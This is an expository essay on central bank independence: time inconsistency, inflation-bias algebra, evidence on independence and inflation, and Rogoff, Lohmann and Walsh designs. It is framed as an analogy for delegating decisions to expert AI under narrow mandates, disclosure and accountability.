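# Independent central banks as a model for deferring to expert AI: narrow mandates, disclosure and accountability

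## What a legislature hands over to a central bank

A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money, keeps the accounts of its commercial banks and sets a short-term interest rate on which most other interest rates depend. In most rich democracies, elected politicians have handed the setting of that rate to a committee of appointed experts. The law gives the committee a goal, usually low and stable inflation, and ordinarily keeps the government from telling its members how to reach it. Economists call such a central bank independent. The Bank of England, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) and the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets the rate for the countries that share the euro, are all independent in this sense, though they differ in how much of the goal they may define.

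On 5 November 2026 the Bank of England raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 4%. Conflict in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, inflation had reached 3.5% in September, and the Bank expected it to rise to around 5% by the middle of 2027, against a target of 2%. The nine members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the British counterpart of the Fed's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), made the decision, and no minister had a vote. Eight members voted for the rise and the ninth, Catherine Mann, wanted one twice as large, according to Anews' *Bank of England raises interest rate to 4%* (2026).

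### How the policy rate reaches prices and jobs

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate a central bank sets to influence spending, employment and prices. In Britain it is called Bank Rate, and it is the interest that commercial banks and similar institutions earn on money they leave overnight at the Bank of England. Hardly anyone outside finance pays or receives it, but *About a rate of (general) interest*, by Bank economists Burr and Willems (2024), explains how it affects prices in the shops. A bank that can earn 4% at the Bank of England has no reason to lend to another bank for less, so Bank Rate sets a floor for overnight lending rates. It also affects rates on longer loans, largely through expectations. The interest rate on a two-year mortgage, for example, depends on where lenders think Bank Rate will go over those two years, plus a margin for risk. Between December 2021 and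 June 2022, Bank Rate rose by a little under one percentage point, while longer-term government borrowing costs rose by nearly 1.7 points, partly because investors expected further increases.

Higher borrowing costs then reduce spending. Burr and Willems cite survey evidence suggesting that a household with a mortgage cuts its spending by £50 when its payments rise by £100. Savers earn more interest but tend not to spend the extra, so they don't make up for the fall in spending. Firms put off buying machines. Higher British rates also attract foreign money and push up the pound, which makes imports cheaper and British exports harder to sell. As orders fall, firms hire fewer people, and workers with fewer alternatives accept smaller pay rises. Firms facing lower costs and weaker demand then raise their prices more slowly. A rate rise therefore reduces inflation partly by increasing unemployment,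 which is a large part of why it matters who sets rates.

If every price and wage adjusted at once, a change in the policy rate would alter the price level but not production or jobs. But before the pandemic only about a fifth of British prices changed in any given month, and employers typically reset wages once a year. Until prices adjust, firms respond to weaker demand by producing less. Over time, prices catch up and the effect on output fades.

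Sticky prices are also the main reason for the delay. A family on a fixed-rate mortgage pays the new rate only when it refinances (though some families start saving earlier, in anticipation), a pay deal runs until the next round of bargaining, and a firm that has just printed its price list keeps it for a while. The delay is hard to measure because central banks raise rates when inflation is already rising, so high rates would appear to cause high inflation in a simple comparison. One solution is to use only the surprise in each decision, which economists measure by how far market interest rates move in a 30-minute window around the MPC's announcement. Using this method on British data from 1997 to 2019, Burr and Willems find that an unexpected rise of one percentage point lowered the price level by 0.3%, with the largest effect after about a year. It also cut output by about 1.3%, with the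 largest effect after about two years, and raised unemployment by half a percentage point, with the largest effect after a year and a half.

Estimates vary by method. Across the British studies in their survey, the peak effect on prices ranges from 0.3% to 1%, so specialists disagree by a factor of three about how strong the tool is. They also disagree about the order of events. In the model behind the Bank of England's older paper *The transmission mechanism of monetary policy*, output responds most after about a year and inflation only after about two. Central bankers usually quote 18 to 24 months for inflation, a figure that Mann, the dissenter of November 2026, had earlier called "a sort of folk wisdom" in need of another look, in *Expectations, lags, and the transmission of monetary policy* (2023). Still, all of these estimates put the full effect at a year or more.

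That delay makes a central bank hard to supervise. In November 2026 the MPC raised the rate while forecasting that inflation would keep rising to a peak of 4.9% in the second quarter of 2027 and return to 2% only in 2029, as finanzen.at's *Im Rahmen der Erwartungen* (2026) reported. In the summer of 2027 it would be too early for a member of parliament to call the decision a failure, and by 2029 they would have to separate its effect from those of energy prices, wars and other events over three years. Burr and Willems admit that the effect of a rate change is difficult to establish even with hindsight. Politicians therefore have to set the goal beforehand and ask for the reasons at the time of the decision, because they cannot rely on judging the result afterwards.

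### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

Economists describe the legislature, acting for the voters, as a principal and the central bank as its agent. A principal has the authority to get something done, and an agent does it on the principal's behalf, usually knowing more about the job and sometimes having different aims. Delegation means handing a decision to the agent while keeping the power to change the terms, as a parliament does when it passes a central bank act that a later parliament can amend. The mandate is the goal or goals that the law sets for the central bank. Carolyn Wilkins, who sits on the Bank of England's committee for financial stability, describes independence in *Central Bank Independence* (2026) as freedom to use tools founded in law to pursue a publicly given mandate, together with hard accountability, and "not a technocratic blank cheque".

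A central bank's freedom depends on what the legislature has handed over. Most of the later literature uses the distinction between goal independence and instrument independence that the economists Debelle and Fischer drew in 1994 in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*. A central bank has goal independence when it can set the final goals of monetary policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence when it can choose how to reach its goals, whoever set them. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because its governor's contract with the government specified the inflation he was to deliver. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither kind, apart from some technical choices about how to reach that rate.

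The Bank of England has instrument independence but not goal independence. Its governor, Bailey (2026), notes in *Central bank independence* that it sets neither its objective nor its target. The Fed has instrument independence, and Debelle and Fischer judge that it also has considerable goal independence because its mandate is vague. The ECB falls between them. A treaty makes price stability its primary objective, in articles that the legal scholar Lastra (2025) calls broad and sparse in *Central Banking in a Time of Crisis*, but the ECB itself turned "price stability" into a figure of 2%.

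The ECB's case shows that a central bank's "goal" includes both an objective and a numerical target. Bailey separates the two and observes that few independent central banks set their own objectives, while practice varies on who sets the target. A committee that can choose between 2% and 4% inflation has a good deal of say over the goal, even if someone else set the objective of "price stability".

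Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have instrument independence but not goal independence. They thought that governments in industrial countries face a real choice between shorter, shallower recessions and steadier inflation, and that a central bank isolated from political pressure is the wrong body to make it. They also found that, across 17 industrial countries, lower inflation was most closely associated with a legal duty to pursue monetary stability and with freedom over instruments, while the rules for appointing governors and board members made no significant difference. This evidence is only suggestive. With both features in the same regression, the legal duty is associated with inflation about 2.3 percentage points lower, but the standard error is 1.6, so the data are consistent with no effect. Their argument about who should make the political choice does not depend on the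 regression and is the better reason for their conclusion.

### Disclosure, accountability and legitimacy

People who defend independent central banks often conflate disclosure with accountability. Disclosure means publishing decisions, votes, minutes, forecasts or transcripts. When the Bank of England announced that the vote was eight to one, with Mann dissenting, that was disclosure, and it would have been even if nobody in Parliament had paid attention.

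Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to a body that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. New Zealand's governor was accountable in this sense because he answered to the government for meeting his contract, and Debelle and Fischer remark that the penalty under such a contract may in practice be dismissal. A central bank can perform well without being accountable. Debelle and Fischer credit Germany's Bundesbank with an enviable record on inflation but find that it had very little accountability, since it did not have to answer to the legislature.

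Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is different from being good at deciding. The ECB had to defend its right to buy government bonds when opponents of the purchases went to court in Germany and the German constitutional court referred the cases to the EU's Court of Justice. As Lastra recounts, the judges had to settle whether the purchases were monetary policy, which the ECB's mandate covers, or economic policy, which it does not. They did not ask whether the purchases were wise, and even wise purchases could have exceeded the mandate. Legality is only one part of legitimacy, but it is the part that most clearly shows the difference between competence and the right to decide.

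### How independence spread

Central bank independence is an old idea, but its legal form is fairly recent. In 1802 the economist Henry Thornton called the Bank of England "quite independent" of the government, though Bailey notes that this independence rested on a convenient balance of interests, not a formal guarantee. The inflation of the 1970s discredited such informal arrangements. The Fed lost control of prices and regained it only under Paul Volcker, while the Bundesbank, which had fought inflation with some success since its foundation in 1957, became the model for other countries. In 1994 Debelle and Fischer listed Chile, France, Mexico, New Zealand and Venezuela as countries that had strengthened their central banks' independence, and in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* Debelle recalls that the subject was "all the rage" that year. Some governments were also under outside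 pressure. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made independence a condition of joining Europe's monetary union, and the International Monetary Fund often made it a condition of its loans. Lastra describes it as a kind of graduation test for governments that wanted a reputation for sound money. Britain held out longer than most. Margaret Thatcher wanted stable prices but not an independent central bank, and the Bank of England became independent only in 1997, under Gordon Brown as finance minister.

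### Taking advice and letting the expert decide

Before 1997 the Bank of England's economists produced forecasts and advised the Treasury on interest rates, but the Treasury made the decision and could reject the advice. Brown's reform left the Bank's expertise unchanged but gave the decision to the MPC, which can set rates even if the minister disagrees.

Delegation also changed what politicians need to understand. A minister who takes advice has to judge each recommendation, at least well enough to know when to refuse it. A legislature that delegates gives up those individual judgements and keeps broader ones, such as whether the goal is still right, whether the experts' reasons are coherent and whether to change the law. In practice, a minister who cannot follow the argument and signs whatever arrives has effectively delegated the decision too, but without a mandate or published reasons.

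Expertise alone is a reason to take advice but not to hand over the decision, since a government that lacks skill can hire skilled people and listen to them. Lastra argues that specialist skill and the slowness of government departments favour handing decisions to an agency, and the point about speed seems right. In monetary policy, though, the main reason for handing over the decision has been the government's own temptations rather than its ignorance. Once people have relied on a promise of low inflation, the government may no longer find it worth keeping, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

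The same distinction applies to AI. An AI system that prepares forecasts for a committee is an adviser, however good its forecasts are, as long as the committee can reject them and sometimes does. A system has delegated authority if its choices take effect without anyone approving each one. Voters and legislators already delegate decisions in this way to experts whose knowledge they cannot match, on condition that the goal is narrow and the reasons are public. Could they defer to a more capable AI on the same terms?

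## Why governments give up control of interest rates

The usual case for taking interest rates away from ministers applies even when they are competent and honest. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) considered a government that understands the economy and wants exactly what its citizens want. They showed that it can still do worse by choosing the best available policy each year than by committing to a rule in advance, because people act today on what they expect the government to do later.

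One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams there, they would stay away and no dams would be needed. But once houses stand on the plain, building dams is the government's best remaining option. Prospective residents can foresee this, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. The government's goals are the same throughout, but once people have built there, it has no reason to keep a promise not to protect them.

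Taxes on savings work the same way, according to *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences issued when the two men won the Nobel prize in economics. A government that wants people to save will promise a low tax on capital. But once the savings exist, taxing them can no longer discourage saving, while taxing wages still discourages work. The government therefore prefers to tax the savings. People foresee this, and in the extreme case they save nothing.

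A promise of low inflation is time-inconsistent for the same reason.

### What the argument assumes

The argument about inflation rests on four premises. The first is that inflation raises output only when it is unexpected, and then only for a while. Employers and unions agree on wages in advance, based on how much they expect prices to rise. If prices rise faster than that, labour is cheaper relative to prices than firms had planned, so they hire more workers. If both sides had foreseen the rise, wages would already include it and firms would not hire more.

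The second premise is that the government would like output to be higher than it normally is. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, justify this by pointing to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which discourage people from working as much as would be efficient. Voters would be better off with slightly more employment, so a government that wants it isn't acting against their interests.

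Third, people understand what the government wants and take it into account when they set wages. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people know roughly how policymakers respond to conditions and notice when a new administration cares more about unemployment than the last one did.

Finally, the argument assumes that nothing holds the government to its promise once employers and unions have signed their contracts, which is the condition delegation is meant to change.

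Before Kydland and Prescott, the economist Milton Friedman had argued for fixed monetary rules on the ground that officials don't know how strong their tools are or how quickly they work. Kydland and Prescott say their case doesn't depend on such ignorance, and that policymakers should follow rules even though they are not "stupid or evil".

### The inflation bias, worked through

Kydland and Prescott wrote their example in terms of unemployment. A common textbook version uses output instead, and treats the policymaker as trying to minimise a loss:

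L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²], where y = π − πᵉ + ε

L is the loss, so smaller is better. π (pi) is inflation, measured as a distance from its best rate, so zero could mean 2% inflation in practice. πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Output, y, is the percentage by which production exceeds or falls short of its normal level. The policymaker wants y to equal k, which is above zero because of the taxes and benefits in the second premise. The weight λ (lambda) is how much the policymaker cares about output compared with inflation. ε (epsilon) is an unpredictable supply shock, such as a good harvest or a jump in the price of oil, and it averages zero. Because misses are squared, large ones add disproportionately to the loss.

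The second equation contains the first premise. Output rises above normal only if inflation exceeds what people expected or a favourable shock arrives.

By the time the policymaker acts, wages are fixed, so πᵉ is a given number. The policymaker sees the shock and picks the inflation rate that makes L as small as possible. Substituting the second equation into the first, differentiating with respect to π and setting the result to zero gives

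π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) = 0

The first term is the harm from slightly more inflation and the rest is the benefit from slightly more output. Solving for inflation gives

π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε) / (1 + λ)

But the public can do this calculation too. It doesn't know the shock, so it replaces ε with its average, zero, and looks for an expectation that the policymaker will in fact choose to fulfil. That means solving πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ), and the answer is

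πᵉ = λk

The term λk is the inflation bias, the extra inflation that results when people expect the policymaker to break a promise of low inflation. Substituting λk for expected inflation gives actual inflation of λk − λε/(1 + λ) and output of ε/(1 + λ). Output therefore averages zero, its normal level. The policymaker still usefully cushions the economy against shocks, but the extra inflation brings no benefit.

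Suppose that λ is 1, k is 2 and no shock occurs. The possible outcomes are then as follows.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises zero inflation and keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| The public believes the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody believes the promise | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government can reduce the loss from 2 to 1 by breaking it, which is better even for the public. That is why people shouldn't believe it. If they expect zero, the government will choose 1. If they expect 1, it will choose 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it will choose 1.75. Expected and actual inflation match only at 2, where more inflation would do as much harm as the extra output would do good. The loss is then 4, whereas a government that could bind itself to zero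 inflation would keep it at 2.

It is also hard for a government to leave this position by simply keeping prices stable. If people expect inflation of 2 and the government delivers zero, output falls to −2 and the loss is 8. Barro and Gordon say that advising a government in this position to keep prices stable is like advising firms to produce more from the same inputs.

If a government cares more about jobs, inflation rises and average output doesn't change. Raising λ from 1 to 2, for example, increases inflation to 4. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this result striking. It is probably the strongest part of the argument, because it shows why electing a more compassionate government wouldn't help.

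Governments can also be tempted to create surprise inflation because it reduces the real value of their debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put American public debt in 1981 at around $1 trillion, so one percentage point of unexpected inflation would have saved the government about $10 billion. That is more than the $8 billion the Fed gained from creating money that year. Lenders can anticipate this temptation, just as wage bargainers can.

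### Reputation, rules and central banks

Governments make promises repeatedly, and a government that cheats this year may lose the public's trust next year. In the worked example, cheating reduces this year's loss by 1. If the public responds by expecting inflation of 2 next year, next year's loss rises from 2 to 4. A government that gives next year's losses more than half the weight it gives this year's will therefore keep its promise, even without a law or an independent central bank.

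Barro and Gordon's own version is less encouraging. They assume that the benefit of surprise inflation rises in proportion to its size, which makes the gain from cheating equal to the loss from one year of distrust. A government that is even slightly impatient then can't sustain zero inflation, and the best promise it can keep is somewhere between zero and the full bias. A government with an election in six months is likely to be impatient. Reputation also depends on everyone agreeing on what counts as cheating and how long distrust should last, and Kenneth Rogoff calls it fragile for this reason in his 1986 paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*.

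Kydland and Prescott recommended rules rather than an independent central bank with discretion over rates. They suggested that Congress pass simple, easily understood rules, such as a constant growth rate for the money supply, so that a breach would be obvious. Any new rule would take effect only after two years. By then people would have renegotiated most of their contracts, so the change would surprise nobody.

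Simple rules fail when something happens that their drafters did not foresee. Rogoff observes that economists in 1960 would have known much less about how to respond to an oil shock than they did by the 1980s, and that a vague escape clause in a monetary law would invite abuse. A rule that requires the central bank to ignore oil shocks removes the inflation bias, but it also removes the useful response to shocks, which is the −λε/(1 + λ) term in the equation for inflation. Delegation is a compromise in which the legislature lets experts respond to events but moves the decision away from the people who gain most by breaking the promise of low inflation. In earlier work, Rogoff went further and proposed a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

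### Objections from inside central banks

Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice chair of the Fed from 1994 to 1996, doubted that the temptation exists. In *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998), he wrote that he had never seen it in his time there. By his account, his colleagues tried to bring unemployment to its normal level, not below it. In the model, this means they set k to zero. The bias λk is then zero whatever the value of λ, so there is no bias for an institution to correct.

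I think Blinder's evidence is good, but it describes officials at an already independent central bank, not politicians who have to win elections. The argument for delegation requires only that politicians have a positive k, and the officials they delegate to might lose it on taking the job. His testimony is stronger evidence against the idea that an independent central banker needs unusual preferences or a special contract to resist temptation.

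McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, raised two further objections. The first is close to Blinder's. How strongly a central bank responds to recessions need not affect how much inflation it creates on average, so it can respond to shocks without adding the inflation bias. In the model, it would set inflation at −λε/(1 + λ), dropping the λk term. Output would behave exactly as before and average inflation would be zero. A central bank that understands the model knows that the bias gains it nothing over the years, and McCallum saw no reason to presume that it would inflate anyway. The counterargument is that cheating still offers a gain in each separate year. The algebra can't settle whether officials would give in to that temptation, because the answer depends on how people behave.

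McCallum's second and more serious objection is that a government would not want to enforce a contract that penalises its central bank for inflation, because once wages are fixed, the government itself would prefer more inflation. McCallum writes that such contracts "merely relocate" the problem. A law granting independence has the same weakness, because the legislature that passed it can repeal it.

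Rogoff had considered a version of this objection in 1986, in which the central bank is a "mere veil" and the government overrules it as soon as they seriously disagree. He replied that legislatures are slow. Changing the law takes hearings, debates and votes, and if surprise inflation works only until people renegotiate their wages, independence only has to last longer than their contracts. But he conceded that some legislators must want to delay the change. Those who represent creditors may want to, because creditors lose from surprise inflation, but a unanimous legislature could act at once.

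Rogoff's reply seems right. McCallum is correct that delegation moves the problem, but moving it is still very useful if reversing the delegation takes a year. Independence therefore has to include this delay, which is what protects the bank. A central bank has little protection if a president can dismiss its governor overnight, even if it is independent by statute.

### Delegating to people who know more

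The argument so far would hold even if central bankers knew no more than ministers. A minister with a doctorate in economics would face the same temptation, and an official of ordinary ability might resist it if ministers could not overrule him. Expertise is a separate reason to delegate. It would apply even if governments always kept their promises, because setting interest rates is difficult and some people are better at it than others.

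In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini model which tasks should go to bureaucrats and which to politicians. Politicians in the model want re-election and do enough to satisfy voters, while bureaucrats want a reputation for talent among professional peers and future employers. The paper concludes that bureaucrats suit technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort, and tasks where it is very uncertain whether a given policymaker has the ability. For tasks that mainly redistribute money, the answer is ambiguous and depends on what instructions the legislature can give the bureaucrat. Politicians prefer to keep these tasks for themselves whether or not that is best for the public.

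Interest rates fit the technical description quite well, though not perfectly. Judging how far a rate rise will reduce inflation two years later takes skill. But a rate rise also takes money from people with mortgages and gives it to savers, and some people lose their jobs. Alesina and Tabellini's argument is therefore stronger for delegating the forecasting and the timing than for delegating the choice of who is made worse off.

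The two cases also call for different institutions. If the problem is temptation, the agent must be hard to overrule, and its brilliance matters less. Ministers who only lack knowledge may need no more than good advice, provided they can recognise it.

Eggertsson and Le Borgne (2004), in *A Political Agency Theory of Central Bank Independence*, offer another explanation that doesn't rely on time inconsistency. They ask why a politician would voluntarily give up the advantages of controlling a policy. They find conditions under which delegating it to an independent agency is worthwhile, and conclude that instrument independence is the desirable form. Commitment is the standard argument for independence but not the only one, so a country could have good grounds for an independent central bank even if Blinder is right.

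### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

To test these arguments, researchers needed a measure of independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti built the best-known index in 1992 from four decades of central bank laws in 72 countries. They scored the laws on how governors are appointed and dismissed, who makes policy, what objectives the bank has and how far it may lend to the government. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of governors was a better guide, and inflation was higher where governors lost their jobs often.

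A year later, Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the most famous comparison, which set 16 industrial countries' rankings for central bank independence against their average inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3% inflation a year, while New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, and some economists began to call it a free lunch. The finding is consistent with the model, in which removing the bias lowers inflation and leaves average output unchanged.

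Sixteen countries is a small sample, though, and nobody assigned independence to them at random. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of the 1920s might have wanted both a strong central bank and stable prices, and would perhaps have got stable prices under a different law. Adam Posen generalized this argument in the 1990s, claiming that low inflation needs political support, which he found above all in the financial sector, and that countries with such support also tend to adopt independent central banks. When he included a measure of the financial sector's opposition to inflation in his comparisons, legal independence no longer helped to predict inflation. He also found that countries with independent central banks did not lose less output when they reduced inflation, as they should have if the public believed those banks more readily.

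Thomas Palley (2019) gives a less flattering account of whose interests are at stake, one that Posen's view leaves room for. He argues that independence entrenches neoliberal interests, and disputes both that governments are prone to causing inflation and that independence would cure it. One can accept that creditors benefit from low inflation without accepting Palley's whole argument, since people on fixed pensions and wages benefit too.

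The indices are another weak point. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* points out that Japan's central bank had little legal independence before 1998 but a good record on inflation. The usual explanation is that the Bank of Japan was freer in practice than on paper. That may well be true, but a researcher who adjusts the score after seeing the inflation rate can make any country fit the theory. The Mercatus Center concludes that legal independence has little power to predict price stability. Posen, by then a member of the MPC, also complained in a 2010 speech, *When Central Banks Buy Bonds*, that the early research had put too much weight on legal forms and long lists of attributes.

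Many countries made their central banks independent in the 1990s, just as inflation was falling almost everywhere, which also makes it harder to tell how much independence contributed to the fall. A 2020 Cato Institute article reports the argument that technology and globalisation caused part of the fall for which central bankers took credit.

In 2010, Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan combined the results of 59 studies and found publication bias: studies showing a clear negative relationship between independence and inflation were more likely to appear in print. After correcting for this, they still found that independence was associated with lower inflation. But most of the studies compare countries that differ in much more than their central bank laws, and this kind of meta-analysis can't correct for a flaw that the studies share. In another 2010 paper, covering more than 100 countries, Klomp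 and de Haan found no general relationship, and a significant one in only a minority of countries. Independence laws probably help somewhat in some countries, but probably much less than the 1993 correlation across 16 countries suggested.

### What happens when politicians push

A more direct approach is to study what happens when politicians pressure a central bank. This avoids having to score statutes and tests whether politicians want looser policy than central bankers do.

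Before the 1972 election, Richard Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chair of the Fed, to keep monetary policy loose, and the White House tapes recorded some of their conversations. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 such contacts and Bill Clinton had six. Not every contact involves pressure, so Drechsel used the well-documented campaign against Burns to separate pressure from ordinary business in a statistical model of the economy. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by around 8%, with no lasting gain in output.

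That pattern is very close to the third row of the table, with more inflation and no benefit. Drechsel also finds that pressure raises expected inflation more than an ordinary rate cut does, which fits the idea that people pay attention to who makes the decision. However, the estimate depends heavily on one president, Nixon, who also ended the dollar's link to gold and imposed price controls in 1971, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

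Political pressure is common elsewhere. Carola Binder read country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards and recorded each account of a government trying to influence policy. According to Halac and Yared's *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* (2020), she found that on average ten per cent of central banks face such pressure, and that it is associated with higher and more persistent inflation. High inflation could cause some of the pressure, since it gives governments more to complain about when the central bank is raising rates. In the United States, the issue resurfaced in August 2025, when Donald Trump tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor.

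Halac and Yared use these findings to extend Barro and Gordon's model to a central bank that faces pressure that varies from year to year and that outsiders can't observe. The best self-enforcing arrangement is a ceiling on inflation, with a spell of high inflation as the penalty for breaking it. If extreme pressure is rare, the best ceiling can be one so tight that the central bank occasionally breaks it. An outbreak of inflation in an emerging economy might therefore be part of the best policy available to a central bank that cannot commit itself. The model has no such outbreaks if an outside body can enforce a promise of low inflation.

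Turkey is the clearest recent example of political control. Its central bank had been independent in law since 2001, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation and wanted them lower. He dismissed the governor, Murat Çetinkaya, in July 2019, and Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, in November 2020. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the policy rate to 19% in March 2021 and lost his job two days later. Under Ağbal's replacement, the central bank cut the rate to 14% by the end of 2021, while inflation was rising. In October 2022, official inflation exceeded 85%.

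Energy prices were pushing up inflation everywhere at the time, but euro-area inflation peaked at under 11%. Refet Gürkaynak, Burçin Kısacıkoğlu and Sang Seok Lee (2023) regard Turkey as an unusually clean experiment because the president's beliefs, not economic conditions, drove the change in policy. It is a less clean test of time inconsistency. In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the government understands the economy and inflates anyway, whereas almost every economist thought Erdoğan's theory of interest rates was wrong. Turkey's experience therefore supports the argument from expertise at least as much as the argument from commitment.

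It also supports Rogoff's point about delay. Erdoğan could dismiss Ağbal by decree, without hearings or a vote in parliament, and he did so before most Turkish firms could have changed any wage contracts. After the May 2023 election, Erdoğan appointed a new governor and allowed rates to rise, and by March 2024 the policy rate had reached 50%.

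## The argument for a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society can do better by putting monetary policy in the hands of someone who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to employment, than the public does. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker, whatever their party politics. People usually choose agents who share their preferences instead, as President Erdoğan did when he kept replacing central bank governors until he had one who would set the interest rates he wanted.

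A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does reduces the inflation bias. Such a person cares less about output and so is less tempted to raise it through surprise inflation. If people know this, they expect lower inflation and agree to smaller wage rises. In the same way, a man who always overspends may do better to hand the household budget to a frugal wife than to a brother who also overspends. The difference in preferences is useful because it offsets a known weakness in the person who delegates.

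### How conservative the banker should be

In the model of the previous section, the loss is L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²], and output is y = π − πᵉ + ε. Suppose that society still judges results by this loss, with its own weight λ on output, but appoints a banker whose weight is λ̂ (lambda-hat). They agree on everything else, including the output goal k. The earlier results then hold with λ̂ in place of λ:

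π = λ̂k − λ̂ε/(1 + λ̂) and y = ε/(1 + λ̂)

A lower λ̂ reduces average inflation, which is λ̂k. It also means that the banker does less to cushion the economy against supply shocks, so output varies more. If σ² is the variance of the shocks, society's expected loss is

E[L] = ½λk² + ½λ̂²k² + ½(λ + λ̂²)σ²/(1 + λ̂)²

The first term is the cost of output averaging zero instead of k, which no choice of banker can change. The second is the cost of the inflation bias, and the third is the cost of the shocks, which affect both inflation and output. Differentiating with respect to λ̂ and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the best banker:

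λ̂k² = σ²(λ − λ̂)/(1 + λ̂)³

The left side is the harm from the higher average inflation that follows when the banker cares slightly more about output. The right side is the benefit from a better response to shocks. If λ̂ is zero, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so a banker with no concern for output is too conservative. If λ̂ equals λ, the right side is zero and the left side is positive, so a banker with the public's preferences isn't conservative enough. The best λ̂ is therefore always between zero and λ. Rogoff writes that the ideal agent puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

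With λ = 1 and k = 2, as before, and shocks with a variance of 4, the outcomes are as follows.

| Banker | Average inflation | Standard deviation of inflation | Standard deviation of output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's preferences (λ̂ = 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cares only about inflation (λ̂ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Best conservative (λ̂ ≈ 0.31) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 1.53 | 3.47 |

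The best conservative central banker cuts average inflation by more than two thirds, but output typically strays 50% further from normal. People who lose their jobs in the deeper recessions bear much of the harm. An earlier version of the paper (Rogoff, 1983) was aptly subtitled "Inflation Gains Versus Stabilization Costs".

A small departure from the public's preferences adds little to the loss from shocks. A banker with the same weight as the public already responds to shocks as the public would like, so lowering λ̂ from 1 to 0.9 increases that loss by only about 0.003, while it reduces the loss from the inflation bias by 0.38. At the other end of the range, a small increase in λ̂ is better, because raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss from the bias but reduces the loss from shocks by 0.33.

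How conservative the banker should be depends on the size of the shocks and on the temptation to push output above normal. If the shocks' standard deviation doubles from 2 to 4, the best λ̂ rises to about 0.53. Once the variance is above 8, a banker who cares only about inflation does worse than one with ordinary preferences. If central bankers don't aim for more than normal output, as Blinder said of his colleagues at the Fed, then k is zero, the condition gives λ̂ = λ, and society should appoint someone who shares its preferences.

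### Overrides, penalties and lower targets

Rogoff's banker responds too weakly to every shock, including the worst. In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed that the government appoint a conservative banker but keep the option of dismissing them, even though using it would harm the government. In an ordinary year the government tolerates the disagreement because the harm from dismissal would outweigh the benefit. After an extreme shock it would be willing to dismiss the banker, who knows this and responds more strongly to keep the job.

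The example shows how this could work. Take the best conservative and hold expected inflation at 0.62. In a year without a shock, the government would like inflation of 1.31, but overruling the banker would reduce the loss by only 0.48. After a bad shock of −4, the banker would choose inflation of about 1.6 and the government would prefer 3.3, so overruling would reduce the loss by about 3. If an override costs the government 2, it leaves the banker alone in the first case and would act in the second. The banker avoids this by raising inflation to about 1.9, just enough to make an override not worth the cost. (In a full solution, people would foresee these concessions and expect slightly more inflation.)

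But the override works only if its cost is in the right range. If the cost were less than 0.48, the government would step in even in ordinary years and the inflation bias would return. If it were very high, the override would make no difference. Rogoff, who made the original proposal, describes such escape clauses in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021) as potentially more flexible than his own approach. He also thinks that central banks were too slow to use one in the 2008 financial crisis, and that this made the recession deeper and longer.

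The other rivals leave the banker's preferences alone and change the incentives. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treated the central banker as an employee whose reward depends on actual inflation. Suppose that a banker with society's preferences loses an extra λk for each percentage point of inflation. The banker's best choice then satisfies

π + λ(π − πᵉ + ε − k) + λk = 0

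The penalty cancels the temptation term, −λk. Inflation becomes −λε/(1 + λ), which averages zero, and output responds to shocks as society would like. In the example, the penalty is 2 per point and the expected loss is 3. Output below k accounts for an unavoidable loss of 2, and shocks account for the other 1, even under the best possible response. A government that could bind itself to the best rule would not have a lower expected loss.

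Walsh found that this penalty works even if the central bank knows things that the government doesn't. The government doesn't need to observe economic shocks, because it penalises only inflation, which everyone can observe. The penalty for each additional point is the same whether inflation is high or low, so it doesn't discourage the banker from letting inflation rise in a bad year and fall in a good one. This is a considerable advantage when the government delegates partly because the banker knows more.

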